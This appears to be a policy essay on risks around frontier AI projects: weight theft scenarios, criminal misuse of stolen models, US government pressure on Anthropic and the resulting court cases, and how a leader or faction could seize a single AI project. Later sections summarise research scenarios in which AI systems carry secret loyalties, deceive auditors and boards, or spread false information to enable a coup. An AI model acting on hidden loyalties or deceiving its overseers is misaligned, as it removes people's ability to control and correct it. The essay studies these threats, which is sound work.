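*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) works through such a theft month by month, using a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China could steal Agent-1, which speeds up research on algorithms by about 50 per cent, or wait for a better model and risk being too late.

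*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of research at OpenBrain, the leading American AI company. A monitoring system detects the transfer, and the American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival. The attacks do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

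OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, so the stolen Agent-2 is out of date within about a month. In August, DeepCent is still improving its copy. It has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20, and its research goes at about half the pace. AI multiplies the speed of DeepCent's research by 10 and OpenBrain's by 25. China's last spy reports the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the Americans catch him. DeepCent is then two months behind, but it has to train its own models from that point on.

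OpenBrain's two-month lead over China in the summer of 2027 represents more research than its six-month lead did in early 2026. Its research was going at 1.5 times normal speed in early 2026, so six months was worth about nine months of ordinary work. By the summer of 2027 the speed is 10 to 25 times normal, so two months is worth between 20 and 50 months. The theft therefore keeps China in the race but still behind.

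The theft also seems to put DeepCent ahead of OpenBrain's American competitors, whose July models only approach what OpenBrain had in January. A theft from a sole leader is dangerous because the thief overtakes everyone who might otherwise have helped to resist it. Russia gains much less, because its attempt to steal the weights fails and the algorithmic secrets it regularly steals are of little use without a major AI project.

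This outcome depends partly on the assumptions that Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and that the company's security is only at SL3. In the background research for the scenario, Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the employees with the most sensitive access are leaking to the other side, which he considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. The scenario also includes only one successful theft of weights. If China could steal each new model as it appeared, the ageing of stolen models would hardly matter, though the shortage of chips still would.

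The most important assumption is that AI speeds up AI research. Without that speedup, six months at half of OpenBrain's pace would have left DeepCent three months of ordinary progress behind, and chips would have mattered far less. The assumption about Chinese computing power may also become outdated. In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a contributor to the scenario defended the forecast for 2027 but said China had a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

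The AI 2027 forecasters have changed their timelines several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, a new scenario, *AI 2040*, placed superintelligence in 2030 unless governments intervened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* then raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent, but rated very fast acceleration less likely because developers must train models further to apply a software improvement.

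By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were more alarmed. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* relied on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

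These revisions to the expected speed of AI progress also affect the risk of theft. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to raise the protection of weights from SL3 to SL5. OpenAI and Anthropic are still at or just below SL3, according to Faisal's account of the security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on in December 2026. If the November forecast is right, the first models that could automate research for a thief may appear before anyone can protect them from a leading state.

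### Criminals and publishers

A criminal group would want a stolen model so that it could use it without safeguards, rather than to compete in AI research. Anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model, so the developer loses control of its safeguards. *AI 2027* gives the example of Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenBrain sells to the public. The model resists users' attempts to trick it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, but when outside evaluators retrain it, they find that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. The American government in the scenario believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

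A gang with few chips could rent some and sell access to the altered model, or it could sell the weights. Selling the weights would bring in money quickly, but every buyer could resell them. A gang that wanted a lasting business would therefore probably keep the weights and charge for access. The police would then have one operation to shut down, and the company renting out the chips might notice what the gang was doing.

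How much the gang could charge depends on what criminals can get for free. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw hackers linked to the Chinese state more than double their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5's chief analyst described DeepSeek as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails." A stolen model will soon lose most of its market if free models are a few months behind the frontier, but if a single project is 18 months ahead and sells nothing, the gang's customers cannot get an equivalent anywhere else.

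A thief who publishes the weights gives up this advantage. The most likely motive is conviction, perhaps an employee's belief that no one should have a monopoly. Publication ends a monopoly more completely than any other theft, and the owner cannot reverse it. Rival states and terrorists get the model without spying, but so do hospitals and small countries. The countries and companies with the most chips can make the most use of it.

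Whether publishing a stolen model does more harm than good depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Forethought argues that keeping models out of dangerous hands matters more if AI enables technologies that strongly favour attack. Software companies can use a published model to find and repair their own flaws, so the danger from hackers might pass after some bad months. A model that helps people make pathogens is different, because one malicious user could do enormous damage and vaccines take time to produce.

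If a stolen model is published, having several companies at about the same level gives less protection than the comparison of the two worlds suggests. Their honest customers already have similar models, so publication most helps the people the companies would have refused to serve. Defenders would be better prepared than in a world with one closed project, but that may not help much against a new disease.

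### Whether diffusion makes theft irrelevant

Sceptics can object that capabilities spread so quickly that stealing them hardly matters. Goertzel argued along these lines, predicting that everyone would have the same capability within months, whoever was ahead. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. On this view, a thief gets a model only months before a similar one becomes free, and even the best security can protect only that short lead.

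The objection is strong today. Someone who stole the weights of a leading American model this month would get a product that anyone can already pay to use and that free models may match within a year. A state could learn something from the weights, and a criminal could remove the model's safeguards, but neither would have a lasting monopoly.

A theft matters more when progress speeds up. In *AI 2027*, two months in the summer of 2027 contain more research than all of 2026. A delay can also be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the model. If an AI can find thousands of serious flaws in common software, a nine-month delay might give engineers time to repair most of them, and a theft on the first day would take that time away.

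Diffusion also depends partly on copying. If the American agencies are right, Chinese developers have kept up partly by distilling American models, so fast diffusion is a poor reason to leave those models unprotected. Ahmed reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation now threaten Chinese developers' ability to keep up. A single project that stopped selling access and publishing its methods would probably slow diffusion further, which would make its weights worth more to a thief.

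## How governments can take control of an AI developer

A foreign state that wants an American model has to steal it or copy it through distillation, but the American government can give orders to the company that owns it. It did so several times in 2026. These episodes tested some of the laws a president might use to take over an AI project, though none was a full seizure, because the government did not dismiss a board or occupy a data centre. They also offer evidence on whether a company that refuses an order is safer with or without rivals.

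### What American law can compel

No American law provides specifically for taking over an AI company. A president who wanted to do it would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for factories, trade and patents.

| Instrument | What the government can compel | What it can't compel |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Acceptance of its orders ahead of other customers'; information about an industry's capacity | Transfer of ownership |
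| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | An end to dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Service to the government |
| Export controls | A licence before chips, software or methods go to foreigners | Delivery of anything to the government |
| Secrecy orders (Invention Secrecy Act, 1951) | Silence about an invention in a patent application | Silence about methods that nobody tries to patent |
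| Procurement bans | Removal from government systems, and sometimes from contractors' work | A change in what the company sells to everyone else |

The Defense Production Act could probably put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for a model that a company already sells. It might also cover compute, because it lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities". It is much less clear that the Act could make a company drop its terms of use or retrain a model. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A supplier can also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold to anyone in the past two years. That second exception almost exactly fits a single project that keeps its best model in-house. But an administration could rewrite these regulations.

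The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A conscription law from 1948 still gives the president a similar power. If a company refuses an order for military goods whose purchase Congress has authorised, the president may take possession of its plant in return for compensation. Lawyers could dispute at length whether a data centre counts as a plant or a model counts as a good.

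Under US export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so a licence requirement could stop some of a developer's own researchers from working on its models. The Commerce Department can impose such a requirement on a single company by sending it a letter.

Emergency economic powers require a foreign threat and a transaction in which a foreign party has an interest. Officials could use them to cut a developer off from overseas customers and investors, but not to run it. Secrecy orders on patent applications are weaker still, since AI companies can avoid them by never applying for patents. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer that takes on secret government work therefore allows the government to classify more of its research.

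Officials may get more from threatening to use these laws than from using them. A company facing years of litigation and lost contracts may give in before any judge decides whether the threat was lawful.

### The limit set in 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him that June, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes but decided against it.

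Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, weakest when Congress opposed it, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. A president who seized an AI project today would probably claim that one of the older laws authorised the seizure and, if that failed, argue that Congress had been silent about AI.

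*Youngstown* restrains a president who acts alone, but it doesn't stop Congress from authorising a seizure, provided the owners receive compensation. The ruling also protects the owners of steel mills better than the owners of software. The steel companies regained exclusive control of their mills after about eight weeks. Officials who controlled an AI project for that long could copy the weights, and a court that later ruled against them would have no reliable way to recover every copy.

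### China's powers over its firms

Chinese companies are much less able to refuse government demands. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property. The Communist Party has branches inside the large technology companies. State investors have also bought 1 per cent "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which give them influence out of proportion to the size of their stakes.

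The government can act without any of these. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ma later gave up control of the company.

Having several AI projects protects against government control only if at least one of them can realistically refuse the government's orders. China has at least six serious AI developers, but this offers little protection because the state can give them all the same order and expect them to obey. American officials also punish companies that cross them, but an American company can sue and has a reasonable chance of winning.

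### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses."

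Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. But Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either restriction.

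In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government and defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces and the second treats it as essential to them.

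Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies began to stop using Claude that day, and the Treasury followed on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here."

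### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It challenged one designation, along with the orders of 27 February, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

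Judge Lin suspended the measures before her in the spring, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

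| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
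| Effect | Blocks this designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

Lin found almost no support for the designation she was reviewing. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon relied on Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Meanwhile, other officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for cyber defence. Lin concluded that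 the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it.

The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier instead of buying Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's argument from *Youngstown*, because the company hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked the authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. *Youngstown* therefore seems to protect a company's property much better than its government business.

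At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic either, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The majority worried that overly restricted models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*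 (2026).

The two rulings are compatible on the designations, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings conflict on free speech because the judges drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive from much the same events. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon expanded its business with the company, and Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

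That is good evidence that the refusal set off the exclusion, but it doesn't explain why Michael's memo counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had made the company riskier. Most plausibly, the contract caused the break and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling will probably matter more for other developers. Every AI company shapes its models' behaviour through training, so under the majority's reading almost any of them could count as a supply-chain risk by insisting on limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the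 majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

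### Withdrawn models, an accord and a task force

The government can also take a model off the market. On 12 June, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, so "de facto" licensing is a fair description of the result.

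In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting the use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department restricted the models itself. The administration had no consistent view on how freely Claude should be available, but in both cases it wanted the final decision.

The Trump administration's public position was that it would leave the AI industry alone. On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, and promised that the government would not "hinder or stifle" AI. He gave few details about the force's work, budget or place in government (Pantazi 2026, *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*). Ten days later the White House presented an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance praised them as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super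 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

By 4 October the AI Force had become the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Congress created the Space Force by statute, but it has given the Super Intelligence Force no authority. By the logic of *Youngstown*, the task force can coordinate its members' existing powers but can't add to them.

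If one group of senior officials can coordinate procurement bans, export licences and sanctions, a company has to consider all of them when it receives an informal request. An accord is formally voluntary, but an AI company deciding whether to sign one in September 2026 knew what had happened to Anthropic in February. All of this gives officials more practice at steering several frontier developers at once, though it does not bring the government close to running one.

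### What the number of companies changed

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", none of which would hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, according to an article in The Information that Lin's order quotes. Hegseth could threaten to exclude Anthropic because it had competitors, so the military could manage without Claude.

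To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose access to the best model is worth 100 to the Pentagon and access to the closest rival's model is worth 90. If the company with the best model refuses to deal with it, the Pentagon loses 10. If a single project is far ahead and the best alternative is worth only 40, the Pentagon loses 60 when that project refuses, which gives the project six times as much leverage. But the government would also gain 60 by seizing the project instead of doing without it, so the government's motive for seizure grows with the project's leverage.

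Blacklisting a sole supplier would leave the armed forces without frontier AI, so Hegseth's threat to do so would hardly be credible. His threat to compel the supplier under the Defense Production Act would be the obvious one to carry out.

Competitors did protect the public from losing access to all frontier models at once. When Anthropic withdrew its two best models for 19 days in June, customers could still go to OpenAI or Google. If the same order had gone to a single dominant project, they would have had no frontier model to use. Rivals also limited what the government could get by force. If officials had taken over Anthropic in March, they would have had one of several near-equal models, and its engineers could have left for other companies that wanted them. Engineers who left a single dominant project would have no other frontier developer to join.

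The rival AI companies did not resist together. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, and he made an example of Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and several technology trade associations filed another. If there were only one AI project, no competitors' engineers could confirm that its worries about the technology were reasonable.

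Having several AI companies protects well against a government seizing the whole frontier, but poorly against pressure to remove limits on how the state uses AI, because the government can get around a refusal with only one willing supplier. The protection against seizure also depends on the companies having similar capabilities. If one pulled well ahead, the others would no longer be good substitutes, and the government would have much the same reasons to seize the leader as it would to seize a sole project.

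### The case for public control

Supporters of the Pentagon's position don't think a company should be able to refuse. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It says a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to an important technology endangers soldiers, even if the supplier means no harm. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

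This is a serious argument. Nobody elected Amodei, and a different chief executive might use the same power to keep a model out of a war that most voters supported. Anthropic's two restrictions were modest, but the same principle would protect broader ones. Yet the argument mainly shows that the Pentagon should be free to buy from someone else, which Lin accepted. Punishing the company for refusing, let alone taking it over, needs further justification.

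Taimur Baig, the chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, made a broader argument in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce bombs as well as electricity. They also think that a few companies on which whole economies depend will turn their wealth into political power, and that public ownership would prevent this. Finally, they argue that the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the underlying research and wrote much of the training data.

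Khanna (2026) responds to them in *Who should own AI?* He thinks the argument is strongest for frontier models and weak for the chip plants and small software firms around them. He points out that inspectors can count uranium and guard reactors, but AI methods have already spread to millions of laptops. He would prefer the state to act as a referee, because he expects state-owned laboratories to be slower and less inventive. His point about diffusion is less persuasive for a single project far ahead of everyone else, since its best model, much like uranium, would be kept in a few guarded buildings.

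Thierer's warning about cronyism applies here too, but holding the government accountable is a more basic difficulty. Elections are too infrequent to settle a dispute like Anthropic's, so accountability depends mostly on courts, legislators and journalists, who need to know what officials are doing. These checks worked only partly in 2026. Lin froze the harshest measures within about a month, and anybody could read the government's reasons and see how weak they were. But in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing models before release.

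Much of what is public came out because Anthropic was a private company with its own money and lawyers, and a right to sue. In a state-owned project, someone who objected to using the AI for mass surveillance would be an employee writing to a superior. They could resign, go to an inspector general or testify to Congress, and officials have sometimes stopped abuses that way. But the government could classify the whole dispute, and there would be no contract for a judge to examine.

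## How a leader or faction could capture a single project

Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court because the Pentagon had to make its demands to an outside company. Someone who captures a project from within doesn't need to make such demands, because they already have authority over the project or access to its systems, and everyone else still treats it as the same lawful organisation. In the past, anyone who wanted to turn a large institution against its owners or its country needed many people to cooperate, but advanced AI might remove that need.

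### Why coups need helpers

A coup is an illegal seizure of government by people who already belong to the regime. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) count eleven in Africa between 2020 and 2025. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but only when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so the plotters depend on many more people than they command.

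In *Seizing Power*, Singh explains how coup plotters win over other officers. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game rather than a battle or an election, as War on the Rocks notes in its review. Each officer wants to join the side that most other officers join, because backing the losers is extremely dangerous, but officers can't easily tell who is winning. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". Generals can do this more credibly than captains, and their coups succeed more often.

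Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, finds the case studies from Ghana and the Soviet Union convincing but the statistics less so. Generals might succeed more often simply because they command more troops.

Staying in power takes even more people. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) estimates how many of them a ruler's most trusted community could supply. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, while keeping order during the conflict in Northern Ireland took as many as 20. Syria's rulers relied on the Alawites, a religious minority who made up 12 per cent of the population, or 120 in every 1,000 people. About 11.4 per cent of Alawites were men aged 20 to 39, so they could supply at most 120 × 0.114 = 13.7 recruits to the security forces per 1,000 Syrians. Including men in their forties raises the maximum to 18.4, still below 20. The regime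 also needed an army, so it had to recruit from communities it trusted less and keep them reasonably content.

A ruler with loyal machines would need fewer people to cooperate. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might bring below $1. Robots can't yet do most of the work of soldiers or police officers, but software could replace many of the officials who can now refuse an order or leak it.

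### What AI could replace

In an April 2025 report, Forethought identifies three things that would make coups easier. All three require AI far more capable than the systems that existed then.

The most straightforward route is an AI workforce that obeys whoever is in office. This could happen without a conspiracy. Forethought imagines an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. Some would then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

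A single project could reduce this danger because no competitors would be pushing it to deliver systems before the rules were finished. It would also have more leverage to refuse an improper demand than Anthropic had in 2026. But if the government runs the project, the head of government can appoint somebody who won't refuse. One decision about whom the AI obeys would then apply in every ministry and regiment.

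Secret loyalties are harder to detect. In 2025 Forethought thought that AI systems could deceive users only in basic ways that were easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing. That would change if a project's leader could give the work to AI systems instead of engineers. A single project with excellent security would be better at stopping a foreign spy from planting a secret loyalty, but worse at exposing one planted by its own leaders, because outside auditors would know much less than the project about how to look for it. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might have the same loyalty.

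If several developers had equally good models, they could check one another's work, and an army could buy from all of them. Forethought recommends this so that no single supplier could carry out a coup. But a third of an automated army is a much larger force than a few battalions. If one of three suppliers had corrupted its systems, the rest of the army would help only if it resisted. Singh's coordination problem would arise here too, because systems that wait for orders in a confusing situation might do nothing.

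Forethought's remaining worry is that a handful of people might have exclusive access to AI systems that plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone else's, and might be able to hide how capable those systems were. Forethought thinks that by 2030 an AI company might be able to afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that outperforms human experts. A single project makes exclusive access more likely because it has no competitors to pressure it into sharing its best systems, though it can also keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and foreign states.

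The risk of capture also depends on how many people inside each project have access to its best model. Senior executives could demand an unrestricted model by arguing that it would make them more productive, and officials could demand one by citing national security. A single project that let its staff, auditors and political opponents use its best model would be safer in this respect than three companies that let only their chief executives use theirs.

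### A head of government

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a coup begins when a head of government cites national security to merge all frontier AI development into a new agency. The merger appears lawful, and he gets exclusive use of the agency's strongest systems. He asks them for political strategy, and his party wins by landslides. He also uses them to watch the population and to find legal grounds for prosecuting opponents, work that governments rarely have enough staff to do. He then arranges a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. By the time he dissolves the legislature, no one can stop him.

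The landslides are the most doubtful step. Forethought admits that nobody knows how much better AI will be than people at persuasion and political strategy, and even a perfect campaign may not win over voters who distrust a government. Without landslides, the leader might need force. In another scenario, the president hacks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. That works only if robots have replaced much of the army. Otherwise, he still has to convince its officers that resistance is hopeless.

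Gradual erosion of the checks on a leader is more plausible in the near future, because it depends on officials carrying out orders rather than on robots. AI could replace the officials who would have objected. A single state project helps such a leader because he can appoint its director and classify its work. He could send the same order to three private companies, but any of their boards or groups of employees might go to court or to the press.

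### Officers who take the sites

In Forethought's military scenario, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the others. A few officers with access to the strongest hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. They then occupy the main government buildings and meet no serious resistance. The false news could quickly become true because thousands of officers would get it from a source they trusted.

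Officers could also take over a single project physically. If soldiers guarded its data centres, the plotters would first have to win over or replace the commander of the guard. They would detain the project's directors and force the few people who held the necessary credentials to surrender those credentials. They could then use the project's systems to disrupt loyal units' communications or plan the next stage of the coup. Other commanders would have to decide within hours whether to fight, perhaps relying on advice that the plotters controlled.

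Plotters who occupy a building may still not control the systems inside it. Engineers might refuse to cooperate or lock everyone out, and the models themselves might refuse illegal orders. Security against spies both helps and hinders the plotters. Limiting credentials to a small group leaves them fewer people to coerce, but cutting a data centre off from outside networks makes it harder to deceive an army from there. The plotters would also need access to the copies of the models already working in the armed forces.

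With three independent projects, the plotters would have to seize all three at once or leave the government with its own AI systems. This route to power still starts with human soldiers, so AI changes it less than the other routes, and past coups are a better guide to it.

### Project leaders

Forethought also tells a story in which the US government appoints Dr Nathan Reeves in 2030 to lead Project Prometheus, a merger of the country's frontier AI work. Once AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn superintelligence into a weapon, so he has his AI workforce make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outsiders test these systems but don't detect the secret loyalty, because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The armed forces put the systems in their drones, tanks and communications.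 When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

No human has to help Reeves knowingly. He seems to believe that he is preventing a disaster, so screening candidates for greed or foreign ties might not have excluded him. But he can succeed only if his staff accept their own replacement, the tests fail, and the armed forces rely on one supplier for robots that can fight without people. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace researchers in 2027, so it may be close. An army that could take over a capital without human soldiers is probably much further off.

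A leader could capture the project without trying to overthrow the government. If the project's AI systems were already loyal to its chief executive, they could help mislead the board, satisfy the auditors and find reasons to remove anyone who asked awkward questions.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, and their duty was to the organisation's mission, not to its investors. But Microsoft, its largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of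 the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

This was a coordination contest of the kind Singh describes, although it was not a coup. A few resignations would have achieved little, but once hundreds of employees had signed a letter, the rest could see which side was going to win. Altman's supporters could reasonably say that employees had corrected a decision the board never properly explained. Many employees also had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares.

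The staff's threat to leave worked because Microsoft could employ them and OpenAI couldn't operate without them. A single project's staff would have nowhere comparable to go, and if AI did most of the work, their departure would hardly matter. The outcome would depend on whom the AI systems obeyed. Altman would have stayed dismissed if such systems had obeyed the board, but if they had obeyed him as chief executive, the board might have been unable to remove him even with every employee on its side.

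### Control of Anthropic

Anthropic has a more elaborate structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a plan that divides control among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company | A majority of the board |
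| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Nobody could take over Anthropic by buying shares. Public shareholders generally can't change the result "regardless of how they vote", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders would keep their majority even after giving away the 80 per cent of their equity that each has pledged. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no majority of them agrees, the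 Class F vote follows the split among Class A votes, so a single founder can't use it alone. The Class F share disappears if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days.

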